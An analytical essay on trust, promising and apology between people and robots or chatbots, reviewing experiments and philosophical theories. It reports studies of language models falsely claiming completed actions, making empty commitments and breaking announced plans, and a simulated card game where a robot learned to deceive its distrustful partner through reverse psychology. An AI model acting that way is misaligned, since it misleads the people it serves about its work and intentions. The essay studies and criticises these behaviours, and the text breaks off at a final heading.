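In the best-known experiment, Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had 26 people follow a robot to a meeting room. The robot guided half of them badly on the way. The experimenters then filled the area with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot offered directions to an exit. All 26 people followed it, including the half it had guided badly a few minutes earlier. In one of the smaller follow-ups, which tested different kinds of failure, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave by the way they had come in.

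The group was small, but strikingly, none of the people who had seen the robot fail went their own way. It is less clear what this shows about trust. They may have assumed that the organisers wouldn't let a robot lead them into danger, in which case they trusted the organisers. They may also have had no time to think of anything better. Following a robot out of a building shows reliance, but the experiment could not show whether anyone would have felt betrayed if the robot had led them the wrong way.

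Cinzia Di Dio and colleagues (2020) studied how preschool and school-age children come to trust a partner in a game, lose that trust and regain it. Some children played with a person and others with a humanoid robot. Overall, the children's trust did not differ much between the two. Three-year-olds tended to trust the person more and seven-year-olds the robot, though these were only trends. The children said they thought the robot had far fewer mental states than the person, yet they treated the two alike in the game.

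This is a problem for anyone who hopes that people's trust will depend on the qualities that deserve it. Baier's and Jones's theories imply that the children should have been warier of a partner to which they attributed fewer thoughts and feelings. Perhaps a simple game required only reliance, so the partner's mind didn't matter. It would be interesting to know whether the children would also have treated the two alike if asked to tell them a secret.

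### Why being trusted is not evidence of being trustworthy

*Should we Trust Social Robots? (2025)* describes situations like these as trust without trustworthiness. People can develop something like interpersonal trust in a social robot because they perceive and treat it as trustworthy, even though it seems to lack the properties that would make it either trustworthy or untrustworthy. The paper concludes that for now people should not trust social robots, because doing so could cause harm and there may be nobody responsible for repairing it.

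People's trust in a robot would be evidence of its trustworthiness if they would have trusted it less had it been less trustworthy. Robinette's experiment comes close to testing this for reliability. Some participants had seen the robot guide badly and others hadn't, but they all followed it. If people's trust doesn't respond to such an obvious failure, it is unlikely to respond to whether the robot takes their interests seriously, which is harder to observe.

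People judge trustworthiness partly by cues such as a friendly voice, eye contact and a confident manner. In humans, these cues are weak evidence of good character because swindlers can fake them, but they have some value because most people find it tiring to fake concern for years. A robot doesn't tire, and its manufacturer can give the same gentle voice to a machine that checks on its patients and to one that doesn't.

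Trust can also keep people from noticing evidence that would undermine it. A patient who trusts the robot may swallow whatever tablets it brings without looking at the label, so she won't notice when they are the wrong ones. The home then receives no complaints and concludes that the robot is doing well.

Some people's trust in a robot is more informative than others'. If nurses who had worked beside the robot for a year, and had seen what it did when lifts broke and patients refused their medicine, were willing to leave it alone with a frail patient, that would be some evidence in its favour. But this would be mainly because of what they had seen, so another nurse could learn more by asking them about that than by asking whether they trusted the robot.

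Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*, recommends something similar. She argues that engaging with social robots involves a façade, which makes them easier to trust but also threatens to undermine that trust. She therefore thinks that trust in a social robot, unlike trust in a person, must rest on an independent judgement that the product is reliable. The patient would do better to ask how often this model arrives on time, and what it does when it can't, than to consider how kindly it speaks to her.

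Many patients in a nursing home can't make that judgement or choose another robot, so somebody has to make the judgement for them. Amugongo and colleagues argue that designers who encourage people to rely too much on a machine, or become attached to it, may themselves violate norms of honesty and respect. If the home chose a robot with a reassuring voice, and the patient sent the nurse away because the voice reassured her, her trust is weak evidence about the robot, but it increases the home's responsibility.

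## Whether robots can make promises and commitments

Hawley's theory of trust doesn't settle whether the care robot committed itself when it said "I will bring your tablets at eight". People use sentences like this to do at least three things.

| What the speaker is doing | Example | What has gone wrong if it doesn't happen | Who can call it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting | A station display gives a train's arrival time | The forecast was false | Nobody, though new evidence can change the forecast |
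| Stating an intention | A nurse mentions that she will have lunch at one | Perhaps nothing, since she may have changed her mind | The speaker |
| Promising | A nurse tells a worried patient that she will be back at eight | The nurse has broken her word to the patient | The patient, who can let the nurse off |

The wording alone doesn't show which of these a speaker is doing. Nurses rarely say "I promise", but "I'll be back at eight" is a promise if a nurse says it so that a patient can stop worrying about her tablets. The robot spoke in much the same circumstances, and the patient believed it. But her belief doesn't show that the robot promised anything, because someone could also believe a station display.

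### Where the obligation comes from

Everyone has a duty not to hurt other people, whether they want that duty or not. Someone who makes a promise seems to create a new duty, owed to one particular person, just by speaking. Hume found this so mysterious that he compared it to transubstantiation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes several attempts to explain how promises create duties.

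One explanation, from John Rawls, treats promising as a social practice. Its central rule is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the right circumstances is to do X unless she has an excuse. The rule makes promises possible, much as the rules of baseball make home runs possible. A robot can presumably make moves in such a practice, since a computer can castle in chess. But Rawls bases the duty to obey the rule on fairness. If the practice is just, those who have voluntarily accepted its benefits must do their part. The nurse benefits because patients believe her and because other people keep their promises to her. The care robot doesn't benefit from the practice, so it can't be a free rider. The nursing home does benefit when patients believe its robot, so this argument gives a duty to the home but not to the robot.

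T. M. Scanlon objects that practice theories put the harm in the wrong place, because a broken promise mainly wrongs the person who received it, not everybody who uses the practice. On his own theory, the obligation comes from the assurance that the speaker gives. Slightly simplified, *A* must do *X* for *B* if:

- *A* voluntarily and intentionally leads *B* to expect that *A* will do *X*;
- *A* knows that *B* wants to be assured of this;
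- *A* aims to give that assurance, and has good reason to think it has succeeded;
- both of them know all this.

The obligation lapses if *B* consents to *X* not being done, or if there is some special justification for not doing it.

The patient expected the tablets and wanted to be sure of getting them. A robot that noticed she was anxious and chose its words to calm her might meet the conditions about knowledge and aims, if states that merely work like beliefs and intentions are enough. A robot that played the same recording to everybody would not, but somebody at the home or the manufacturer would have chosen the recording, knowing that patients want to be sure of their medicine. If the home is *A*, it meets Scanlon's conditions fairly well. The home gave the patient an assurance and used the robot to deliver it, as it might have used a letter.

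In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that promises always create commitments and entitlements between particular parties, and that treating a chatbot as somebody's proxy doesn't close the responsibility gap this leaves. The objection is serious when a machine generates its own wording. If the care robot ran on a language model and told a frightened patient that it would sit with her until she fell asleep, nobody at the home would have chosen those words or known about them. It seems too much to say that the home promised to keep her company. The home would still owe her a quick correction, because it chose to let the machine speak to patients unsupervised. The proxy account works well enough for the tablets, which the home did send the robot to deliver.

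Scanlon's theory also faces an old charge of circularity. The patient's confidence is supposed to create the obligation, but her best reason for confidence would normally be that the speaker already has an obligation. The robot's patient can rely on its excellent record instead, which avoids the circularity but also gives her a reason to treat what the robot says as a very good forecast.

Other philosophers think that people simply have a power to bind themselves. H. L. A. Hart says that a promise gives its recipient temporary authority over something the speaker previously had the right to decide. Joseph Raz thinks people have this power because it is valuable to be able to commit oneself to others. David Owens thinks they have it because people often want authority over what somebody else does, even apart from wanting to know what that person will do. The patient could easily want such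 authority over the robot. But the robot has no such authority to give her, because the home decides where it goes at eight o'clock. The home also controls most of the nurse's working day, but she has some discretion, and she could promise to drop in with a newspaper after her shift. A robot would likewise need some time or choices of its own before it could give anyone authority over them. On this theory, giving it a richer mind wouldn't help unless the home also gave it some independence.

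Margaret Gilbert treats a promise as a joint commitment, which the parties create when each openly expresses readiness to commit them both. The patient does her part by saying "lovely, I'll wait for you". Whether the robot does its part depends on whether its words express any readiness, and Scanlon's conditions raised the same difficulty.

### Whether machines can keep track of what they have promised

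Whatever creates the obligation, someone who makes a promise in good faith must believe she can keep it. Language models often fail to meet this condition. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied sentences like "I'll remind you tomorrow" from chatbots that could do nothing until the user wrote again. They call such a sentence an *empty commitment* because, when the chatbot produces it, nothing in the system could carry out the action.

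Researchers gave four fairly small models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9 per cent of the replies failed. Most of the failures were empty commitments, and the rest were claims to have already done something the model had not done. A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a failure rate of only 4.4 per cent, mainly because it told users that it couldn't do what they wanted. The same model also judged all the replies, including its own, and human checkers found that it called replies failures too readily. Even after the researchers discounted every such disagreement, the small models failed in at least 31.5 per cent of cases.

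The care robot's sentence was not empty by this standard, because its clock would send it to the trolley and it could reach the patient on most evenings. If it had added "I'll let you know if I'm late" but had no way of contacting her from another floor, that commitment would have been empty.

Promisors also have to know who can release them from a promise. If a nurse has promised to bring a patient tablets and a cleaner tells her not to bother, she should still bring them, or at least check with the patient. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested this in a simulated workplace chat, where an assistant promised a colleague that it would do a task and somebody then cancelled it. Without instructions about who could cancel, two of the larger models dropped the task in 89 and 83 per cent of runs when a different colleague told them to. Some of this was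 probably forgetfulness or confusion, since they also dropped 31 and 17 per cent of tasks that nobody had cancelled. One small model had the opposite problem, carrying out the task in 69 per cent of runs after the person it had promised had called it off.

Adding a paragraph that explained who could cancel a promise mostly corrected the larger models' errors. The small models needed a record of whether the promise still stood, and when the models kept this record themselves, four out of five stopped carrying out cancelled promises. So engineers can build a machine that treats a promise as something one particular person controls, which is a central part of the ordinary idea of a promise. But this doesn't show that the machine can make promises, since a good secretary can treat her employer's promises the same way without having made any of them.

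### Michael and Salice's sense of commitment

In *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, Michael and Salice (2016) suggest that roboticists can make progress without deciding whether robots can really promise. They distinguish strict commitment, where one party gives an assurance and the other acknowledges it, from a *sense* of commitment, which people can have without any agreement.

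Their example is two factory workers, Polly and Pam, who smoke together on a balcony every afternoon. One day Polly doesn't come. She never said she would, but after two or three years of smoking together she would probably feel that she owed Pam an explanation. She would feel it more strongly if Pam had stopped bringing a lighter because Polly always had one, or had climbed five flights of stairs to get there. Repetition, reliance and effort can all strengthen the sense of commitment. The care robot case involved both repetition and reliance, since the robot had come nearly every evening for months and the patient had sent the nurse away.

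More exactly, suppose that somebody has a goal and needs another's contribution to reach it. She has a sense that the other is committed to the extent that she expects the contribution because she needs it. The other has a sense of being committed to the extent that the belief that she expects it motivates him. With a robot on one side, this gives four possibilities:

- The patient takes her tablets partly because she thinks the robot expects her to.
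- The patient expects the robot to come because she needs it to.
- The robot comes partly because it registers that she expects it.
- The robot expects the patient to do her part, for instance by being in her room.

Michael and Salice think all four could be useful. Commitments make behaviour predictable even when people's desires change, so others can plan around it and take risks they otherwise wouldn't. For example, people don't lift one end of a heavy table unless they expect someone else to lift the other. A rescue worker might have to rely on a robot to do her own part safely.

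Michael and Salice expect the objection that robots can't commit, and they present it as a dilemma. Honouring a commitment means resisting a more tempting option, but a robot always does whatever its program values most. If engineers make it value keeping its commitments most, it seems to act because of the program, not the commitment. Michael and Salice set this objection aside without answering it. People often act as if a commitment existed when they would deny that it did. A man who picks up a ball while tidying may feel that he now owes his dog a game, and someone may get angry with his phone, as if it had betrayed him, when the battery dies and he loses the address of a party. So engineers could aim for this sense of commitment and leave the question of strict commitment to philosophers.

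The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. A nurse may keep her word because her parents raised her to, but when she comes at eight as promised, she still comes because she said she would. Similarly, if a robot goes to a patient because it told her it would, and would not have gone otherwise, then what it told her is part of the explanation, even though the robot's program explains why its words to her have that effect.

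In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play six games, including one in which a lake collapses if the group catches too many fish. The researchers assigned each player a public announcement, which the rules made non-binding. Each model saw all the announcements, then chose its own action in private. On average the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The study shows that an announcement alone doesn't hold these models to a course of action, but a person might not feel bound either by a plan that somebody else had announced in her name. A better test of commitment would let the model make its own promise to somebody who then gave something up because of it.

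Michael and Salice suggest six things that could help build a sense of commitment: concern for reputation, emotions, eye contact, movements that make the robot's next action easy to predict, closely coordinated tasks, and readiness to help a partner who is struggling. They say a robot need not really feel guilt if some internal state plays the same role and discourages it from letting people down. A robot's face may be unable to show emotion convincingly, or may look disturbingly close to human, in which case posture or tone of voice might work better. They also describe Rackham, a museum guide robot that agreed to show visitors round, checked that they were following, and adjusted its speed to theirs. Salice and Michael (2017), in *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction*, add that sharing a commitment to a goal involves belonging to a group, so people would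 also have to identify with a group that included the robot.

### Is it only an appearance?

An obvious objection is that this approach makes people feel that someone owes them something when nobody does. Michael and Salice say they have not shown that people would be right to think a robot could honour commitments. The objection is stronger against some of their proposals than others.

Eye contact by itself would make the patient more confident in the robot without making it any more likely to come. If the robot also registered that she was counting on it, and looked harder for another route because of that, she would have a reason for her confidence, even if the robot had no obligation to her in the strict sense. Engineers should therefore first build robots that respond in this way to a patient's reliance, and let her confidence grow from what the robot does.

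Getting patients to feel committed *to* the robot is harder to defend. A woman who takes her tablets so as not to let the robot down may be healthier for it, but the home is relying on her feeling an obligation she doesn't have. Unlike the dog, which wanted its game, the robot doesn't want anything from her.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026) is more optimistic about real commitment, arguing in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that an AI system can be accountable if it is strongly enough committed to the relevant norms. On this view, researchers could test experimentally whether a system has such commitments. But being committed to a norm is different from being committed to a person. A robot might hold firmly to the norm that patients should get their medicine on time without having given any particular patient a special claim on it. It would come closer to promising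 if it also held to a norm of doing what it had told people it would do, unless they released it.

### Promises without obligations

Mark Burgess avoids most of these disputes by defining a promise as an intention that an agent has made known to others. An agent can be a person, a program or a cell, and Burgess counts even a door handle as promising, by its shape, to open the door. The basic rule of his Promise Theory is that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another. The theory dates from 2004 and grew out of CFEngine, software that manages large numbers of computers without central control. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies it to both people and AI systems.

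If $S$ is the care robot, $R$ the patient and $b$ the delivery of the tablets at eight, two promises are needed:

$$S \xrightarrow{+b} R \qquad\qquad R \xrightarrow{-b} S$$

The robot offers the delivery and the patient promises to accept it. Only if both keep their promises can the robot's action affect her, and if what she accepts differs from what it offers, only the overlap counts. The robot's offer also depended on a working lift. Calling that condition $c$, Burgess writes the offer as

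$$S \xrightarrow{+b\,|\,c} R$$

and says that this is not yet a promise unless information about the condition goes with it. The robot told the patient when it would come but not that it needed the lift, so even by this undemanding standard its promise was defective.

Promise Theory keeps much of the ordinary idea of a promise. A promise is about the speaker's own conduct, its recipient can refuse it, and other agents plan around it. A robot that says "the nurse will come" has overstepped, just as a person would by promising on a colleague's behalf without asking. But the theory leaves out obligation. The robot's promise doesn't give the patient a right to the tablets, and she doesn't need to release the robot because it was never bound to her. If the robot doesn't keep its promise, she can assess it as less trustworthy and look for another supplier. Burgess treats moral culpability as a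 human judgement about good or bad intent, which falls outside the theory.

This is sensible for engineers who want a network to survive when parts of it fail. It gives strange results in a nursing home because of Burgess's Downstream Principle, which gives the receiver the final say over the outcome. If a provider lets the receiver down, the receiver "only has its own policy to blame" for not arranging a backup. But the patient did have a backup, the nurse, and gave it up because the robot said it was coming. People make promises largely so that others can safely do this, and a theory under which the patient should keep the nurse waiting just in case leaves that out. Burgess also links the receiver's responsibility to her freedom to get the service elsewhere, and a bedridden patient often has very little of that freedom.

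In a later paper, *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) holds an AI agent's owner ultimately responsible for it. On this view, the home, as the owner, would be responsible for the missed tablets. Burgess also imagines that people might treat such agents first as artefacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals.

### After the broken promise

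At half past eight the patient still has no tablets. A nurse who had broken her word would owe the patient an explanation, an apology, and the tablets themselves, if it was still safe to take them. A robot can report that the lift broke down and call somebody to bring the medicine, but it is harder for a robot to apologize.

The philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of a *categorical apology*, the weightiest kind. Among other things, the person apologising gets the facts right, accepts blame that is really hers, names the principle she broke, commits herself to doing better, and feels sorrow or guilt. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots can offer only *rote* apologies, no weightier than a recorded apology for a delay. In their view, an apology is an act, not a report that could be true or false, and it requires beliefs about oneself that chatbots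 lack. They add that chatbots apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the chatbot has done anything wrong, and that many retain nothing of the conversation once it ends.

Engineers could repair the last two defects. A care robot could record what it said to each patient, apologise only when it had failed her, and ring the nurse the next time the lift broke. Magnus and colleagues accept that future chatbots might credibly signal that they would avoid an error, and might express remorse in proportion to the harm. Such outputs would be informative, but the robot would still need the standing to accept blame. If it was never responsible for the missed dose, "I'm sorry, it was my fault" is untrue, however well it behaves afterwards. If a technician changes its program overnight, the robot can truthfully predict that the failure won't happen again, but it was the technician who put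 things right.

People do respond to apologies from machines. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and asked which of two apologies they preferred. They generally favoured apologies that explained what had gone wrong over ones that only said sorry or expressed sympathy, although sympathy did better when the mistake was a sexist assumption. The participants judged apologies to a fictional user, whose problem the chatbot then fixed, so the study is little evidence of how someone who has missed her medicine would respond to an apology.

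When a robot promises to do better after a failure and then breaks that promise, people's trust falls more sharply than when it fails after a simpler attempt to repair trust, according to research that *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews. In experiments that *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes, no apology, explanation, promise or denial fully restored people's view of a robot's ability or integrity after three failures.

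Completing a task seems to restore trust better than explaining a failure. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates that someone with low trust in a delivery robot had a 21 per cent chance of regaining high trust after a successful delivery, but only a 10 per cent chance after a failed one with a long explanation. For people whose trust was still high, denying fault and blaming something else preserved it best. The researchers advise against denials that deceive people, and their result shows why an apology shouldn't be judged by whether it restores trust. The care robot could truthfully blame the lift and keep the patient's confidence, while leaving out that it had waited there without calling anybody. An honest account would include both facts, and the patient would be justified if she then trusted the robot less.

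So a person has to make the apology, and the manager of the home is the obvious choice. The home assured the patient, through the robot, that her tablets would come at eight, but nobody had arranged what would happen if the robot got stuck. The manager can truthfully admit this and accept the blame, which the robot can't. She can also change what the robot says in future. "I'm due at eight, and if I can't get to you by ten past I'll call the nurse" would be better, provided that the robot has a way to call her.

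## Robots that learn whom to trust

Suppose a patient tells a care robot that she has already taken her tablets. If she is right, a second dose could harm her, but if she is wrong and the robot believes her, she will miss a dose. The robot has to decide whether to rely on what she says. Some roboticists have built robots that make such decisions by recording how often each person has been right. They call this the robot's trust in people, but they usually mean its willingness to rely on them, so "reliance" would be the safer word.

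Lange, Kirtay and Hafner (2023) note in *From Human to Robot Interactions* that far more researchers study people's trust in robots than robots' trust in people. But robots' trust in people is the kind that matters if Loh's requirement means that a responsible agent must be good at deciding whom to rely on.

### How children learn to discount bad advice

The robot experiments copy experiments on children. Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman (2011), in *The Development of Distrust*, had 90 children aged three to five watch an adult give someone either correct advice (a "helper") or incorrect advice (a "tricker") about where to find a hidden sticker. The same adult then advised the child. According to New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?* (2011), the three-year-olds trusted 94 per cent of the helpers and 91 per cent of the trickers. Four-year-olds could say which adults lied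 but often took their advice anyway, and only the five-year-olds used what they had seen to judge the advice they were given. The older children were also warier of helpers, whom the five-year-olds trusted only 60 per cent of the time.

Other psychologists have children watch two people name familiar objects, then see whose name for an unfamiliar object the children accept. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, made this harder by using two informants who both made mistakes, for example one who was right 75 per cent of the time and one who was right 25 per cent of the time. In naming games like these, four-year-olds typically believe the more accurate speaker, while three-year-olds do so only under certain conditions. But in *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, where children and adults chose between a teacher and the Internet,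 past accuracy did not have the expected influence.

Vanderbilt's results may depend on *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people that may differ from one's own. In the usual test, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that children begin to understand such false beliefs at three or four, but not dependably until five or six. Recognizing a tricker takes a similar ability, because the tricker knows where the sticker is and wants the child to think it is somewhere else.

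### A robot plays the sticker game

In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) gave this test to Pepper, a humanoid robot. Their work is in developmental robotics, which bases the design of robots on how children acquire abilities, and it extends a model that Massimiliano Patacchiola and Angelo Cangelosi published in 2016. A person sits across a table from the robot, with two places, *a* and *b*, marked between them.

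1. The robot takes pictures of the person's face, so that it can keep a separate record for each informant.
2. The person puts a sticker on one of the two places and tells the robot where to look. Helpers always tell the truth and trickers never do.
3. The robot follows the advice, checks whether the sticker is there, and stores an *episode*, which records where the sticker was and what the person said.
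4. After six rounds, three with the sticker in each place, the robot uses the episodes to build a Bayesian network for that person.
5. In later rounds the robot uses the network to decide where to look, and adds each new episode to the record.

A *Bayesian network* is a set of variables with links showing which variables affect the probabilities of others. This one has four variables, each with the value *a* or *b*. $X_I$ is where the informant believes the sticker is, and $Y_I$ is where he says it is. $X_R$ is where the robot believes it is, and $Y_R$ is where the robot looks. What the informant says depends on what he believes, and where the robot looks depends on its own belief and on what the informant says.

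Vinanzi and colleagues ran the system with a "mature" and an "immature" theory of mind, which record bad advice differently. If a tricker points to *a* when the sticker is at *b*, the immature version records that the tricker believed it was at *a*, while the mature version records that the tricker believed it was at *b* but pointed to *a*.

| | Mature, helper | Mature, tricker | Immature, helper | Immature, tricker |
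|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informant says *a*: probability for looking at *a* | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Robot sees the sticker at *a*: probability that the informant would say *a* | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The robot looks wherever the probability is higher. The mature version therefore did what helpers said and the opposite of what trickers said, like the five-year-olds, while the immature version did what everybody said, like the three-year-olds.

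A probability of 0.65 seems low for a helper with a perfect record, but the figures fit a network that adds one imaginary episode of each kind to its counts. With three episodes in which the sticker was where the helper said, that gives $(3+1)/(3+2) = 0.8$. The robot has never seen a helper point to the wrong place, so the probability for that case stays at 0.5. Until the robot looks, either case is possible, and the average of 0.8 and 0.5 is 0.65.

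The engineers chose whether the robot ran the immature or the mature version, so they reproduced the difference between younger and older children but not the development that leads from one to the other. They also supplied the network's structure, which helps explain why six rounds were enough. Mao and colleagues describe a system called ToMnet that had to learn much more for itself. It needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby, who would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to learn that way.

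### Working out which informant is right

A robot could pass the sticker test without representing anybody's beliefs, just by counting right and wrong answers. The following example is only an illustration. Two members of staff, Ana and Ben, tell the care robot which of two cupboards holds a patient's tablets. At first the robot knows nothing about either of them and treats every degree of reliability as equally likely. After $s$ correct and $f$ wrong answers, its estimate of the chance that the next answer will be correct is

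$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

This is one half for both of them at the start. Ana then gives three correct answers and Ben gives three wrong ones, so the estimates become

$$\text{Ana: } \frac{3+1}{3+0+2} = 0.8 \qquad\qquad \text{Ben: } \frac{0+1}{0+3+2} = 0.2$$

Now Ana says that the tablets are in the left cupboard and Ben says that they are in the right one. Suppose the robot had no reason to favour either cupboard, and that Ana's and Ben's answers are independent once we fix where the tablets are. If the tablets are on the left, Ana is right and Ben is wrong. If they are on the right, it is the other way round. So the odds in favour of Ana's answer are

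$$\frac{0.8 \times (1-0.2)}{(1-0.8) \times 0.2} = \frac{0.64}{0.04} = 16$$

or 16 to 1, which is a probability of about 94 per cent. Ana's word alone would give only 4 to 1. Ben's answer makes hers *more* credible, because someone who is wrong four times out of five is useful as long as the robot does the opposite of what he says.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If Ben contradicts Ana whatever she says, his answer adds nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1. It also matters why he was wrong before. Suppose somebody had moved the tablets each time after Ben last looked. He then has an excuse, and his three errors are weak evidence of how reliable he is when he has just opened the cupboard. If the robot disregarded them and reset his reliability to 0.5, the odds would be 4 to 1, and if it gave him 0.8 because he has just looked, they would be even.

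Young children can sometimes take excuses into account. Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009), in *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed*, had 67 children play a game with a puppet that misidentified a hidden toy three times. For some children the puppet had an excuse, such as having only felt a toy when it needed to see its colour. For the others it had all the information it needed. The puppet then examined another toy properly and contradicted the child's guess. Of the children who had seen excusable errors, 71 per cent believed the puppet both times, compared with 34 per cent of the others. But in an earlier study by the same researchers, children didn't excuse a speaker who had misnamed objects while wearing a blindfold, even though they understood why she had gone wrong.

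Vinanzi and colleagues say their robot can tell trickery from honest error by estimating what the informant believes. This seems doubtful, because the mature version of the robot treats a misleading suggestion as a deception. In a nursing home, such a robot would record a confused patient as a liar. The problem could not arise in their experiment because the informants had placed the sticker themselves and always knew where it was.

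### First impressions of strangers

The robot also needs some way to treat people it has never met. Vinanzi and colleagues gave it an *episodic memory*, a store of particular past events, from which it builds a network for each newcomer. The aim was for old memories to fade and surprising ones to last. Each episode gets an importance

$$v = \frac{|I - H|}{\Delta t + 1}$$

where $I$ is the information in the episode, which is higher the less probable the episode was, $H$ is the average information in that informant's episodes, and $\Delta t$ is the time since it happened. The robot forgets episodes with a very low $v$ and makes two or three copies of those with a high one. It then draws five episodes from the result and adds a mirror image of each, with the two places swapped, so that it doesn't come to prefer one side of the table.

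Suppose an informant has been right three times out of four, and his answers count only as right or wrong. The wrong answer carries 2 bits of information, about 1.19 more than the average of 0.81. Two time steps later, its importance is $1.19/3$, or about 0.40, and the robot makes two copies of it. A right answer of the same age has an importance of about 0.13, and the robot makes one copy.

In simulations, Vinanzi and colleagues gave the robot eight informants, varying the mix from all helpers to all trickers, and then tested how it judged somebody new. The more often people had tricked it, the more it tended to distrust the newcomer. They compare this with Erik Erikson's theory that infants learn from the care they receive whether the world is dependable.

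The formula measures surprise, though they also say that it makes betrayals hard to forget. If a habitual liar tells the truth once, that episode is as surprising as a lie from a habitually honest person, and the robot copies it as often. People remember unexpected honesty too, but without feeling betrayed by it.

The memory system also raises a question of fairness, because the robot would be suspicious of a new nurse for what other people had done. Some prior expectation is unavoidable, and the robot revises this one as it gets to know her. Still, a person in the robot's place might realise that she had done nothing to deserve the suspicion and give her the benefit of the doubt.

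### Learning names, and saving effort

Patacchiola and Cangelosi later built a fuller architecture in which a humanoid robot learns the names of objects from people and favours reliable sources. Learning names differs from finding stickers because the robot keeps what it learns. If someone who taught it names later proves unreliable, the robot should reconsider those names as well as ignore that person in future. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* investigates whether children reconsider what they have learned in this way.

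Lange and colleagues describe another approach, in which the robot's trust in a partner depends on *cognitive load*, roughly the amount of processing a task requires of the robot. A partner who makes the task easier earns more trust. This measure can mislead the robot, because a con artist can also make a task easier, while an honest colleague who points out a complication makes it harder. Lange and colleagues knew of no study of how trustworthy people would find a robot that assessed its partners in any of these ways.

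### A robot that tricked its partner

A robot that can estimate trust can also use the estimate to influence people. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) simulated the card game Cheat, in which players put cards face down and may lie about them. A simulated person and a robot play together against an opponent. The robot knows whether the opponent is lying and advises its partner whether to challenge him. The partner's trust changes only when a challenge reveals whether the advice was good. A partner with little trust in the robot tends to do the opposite of what it says.

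Yu and colleagues first rewarded the robot only for the team's performance. It learned to exploit distrustful partners through what they call reverse psychology, telling them not to challenge when it wanted them to. A successful challenge helps the team by leaving the opponent with more cards to get rid of, but it also shows that the advice was false, so the partner trusts the robot even less. The researchers therefore trained two other policies with an additional reward for being trusted. One received it all the time, and the other, which the researchers recommend, received it only when trust was low.

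| What earned a reward | Tricks while the opponent was lying | Tricks while the opponent was honest | Accuracy when trust was low | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance only | 3,484 | 454 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Performance and trust | 1,338 | 1,547 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Performance, and trust when it was low | 192 | 1,468 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Accuracy is how often the partner judged the opponent correctly after hearing the advice. Yu and colleagues think the last policy strikes the best balance between trust and performance. But it mainly gave up tricks that the partner could detect. When the opponent is honest, a successful trick leaves the cards face down, so the partner never finds out. The recommended policy used more than three times as many of these undetected tricks as the original one. With distrustful partners, its advice also led to lower accuracy than random advice, which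 achieved 0.53.

This is to be expected when a robot is rewarded for being trusted rather than for being trustworthy. A care robot trained this way might tell a contrary patient that she needn't take her tablets, because that gets her to take them. The simulation used partners that followed simple rules instead of real people, so it doesn't show how often such tricks would work on patients. It does show that a robot can model somebody's trust quite well without taking into account whether that trust is warranted.

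### Work since 2025

More recent research has mostly continued to estimate how much people trust the robot. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) uses signs such as how quickly a worker responds to a robot arm and whether her hand keeps pace with it. These signs are indirect, since a worker may respond slowly for another reason, such as a sore wrist. The trust model in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* roughly matched participants' typical ratings of their trust in the robot.

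Other researchers have studied whether the robot understands its partner. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), some robots wrongly assumed that a cautious partner liked taking risks, or that a risk-taking partner was cautious. People rated these robots as less trustworthy, and their trust declined over time. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, propose that robots should interpret human actions accurately and make their own intentions clear, so that people's trust matches what the robot can do. Matching trust to ability is a better aim than increasing trust, and the tricks in the card game would conflict with that aim. But these projects do not address whether the robot should believe what the person tells it.

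Psychologists have found that children consider more than how often somebody is right. In *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, children relied more on informative statements of unknown accuracy than on tautologies, which are always true. A robot that only counted correct answers would give a perfect score to a porter who always said that the tablets were either in the left cupboard or somewhere else. *Developmental Shifts in the Use of Accuracy and Calibration* (2026) examines whether learners notice that an informant is *calibrated*, meaning confident when she knows the answer and hesitant when she doesn't. A nurse who says "I'm not sure, but try the left one" and is wrong misleads the robot less than one who is wrong but certain. Engineers could add measures of informativeness and calibration to a model like Vinanzi's without changing its approach much.

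### What a record leaves out

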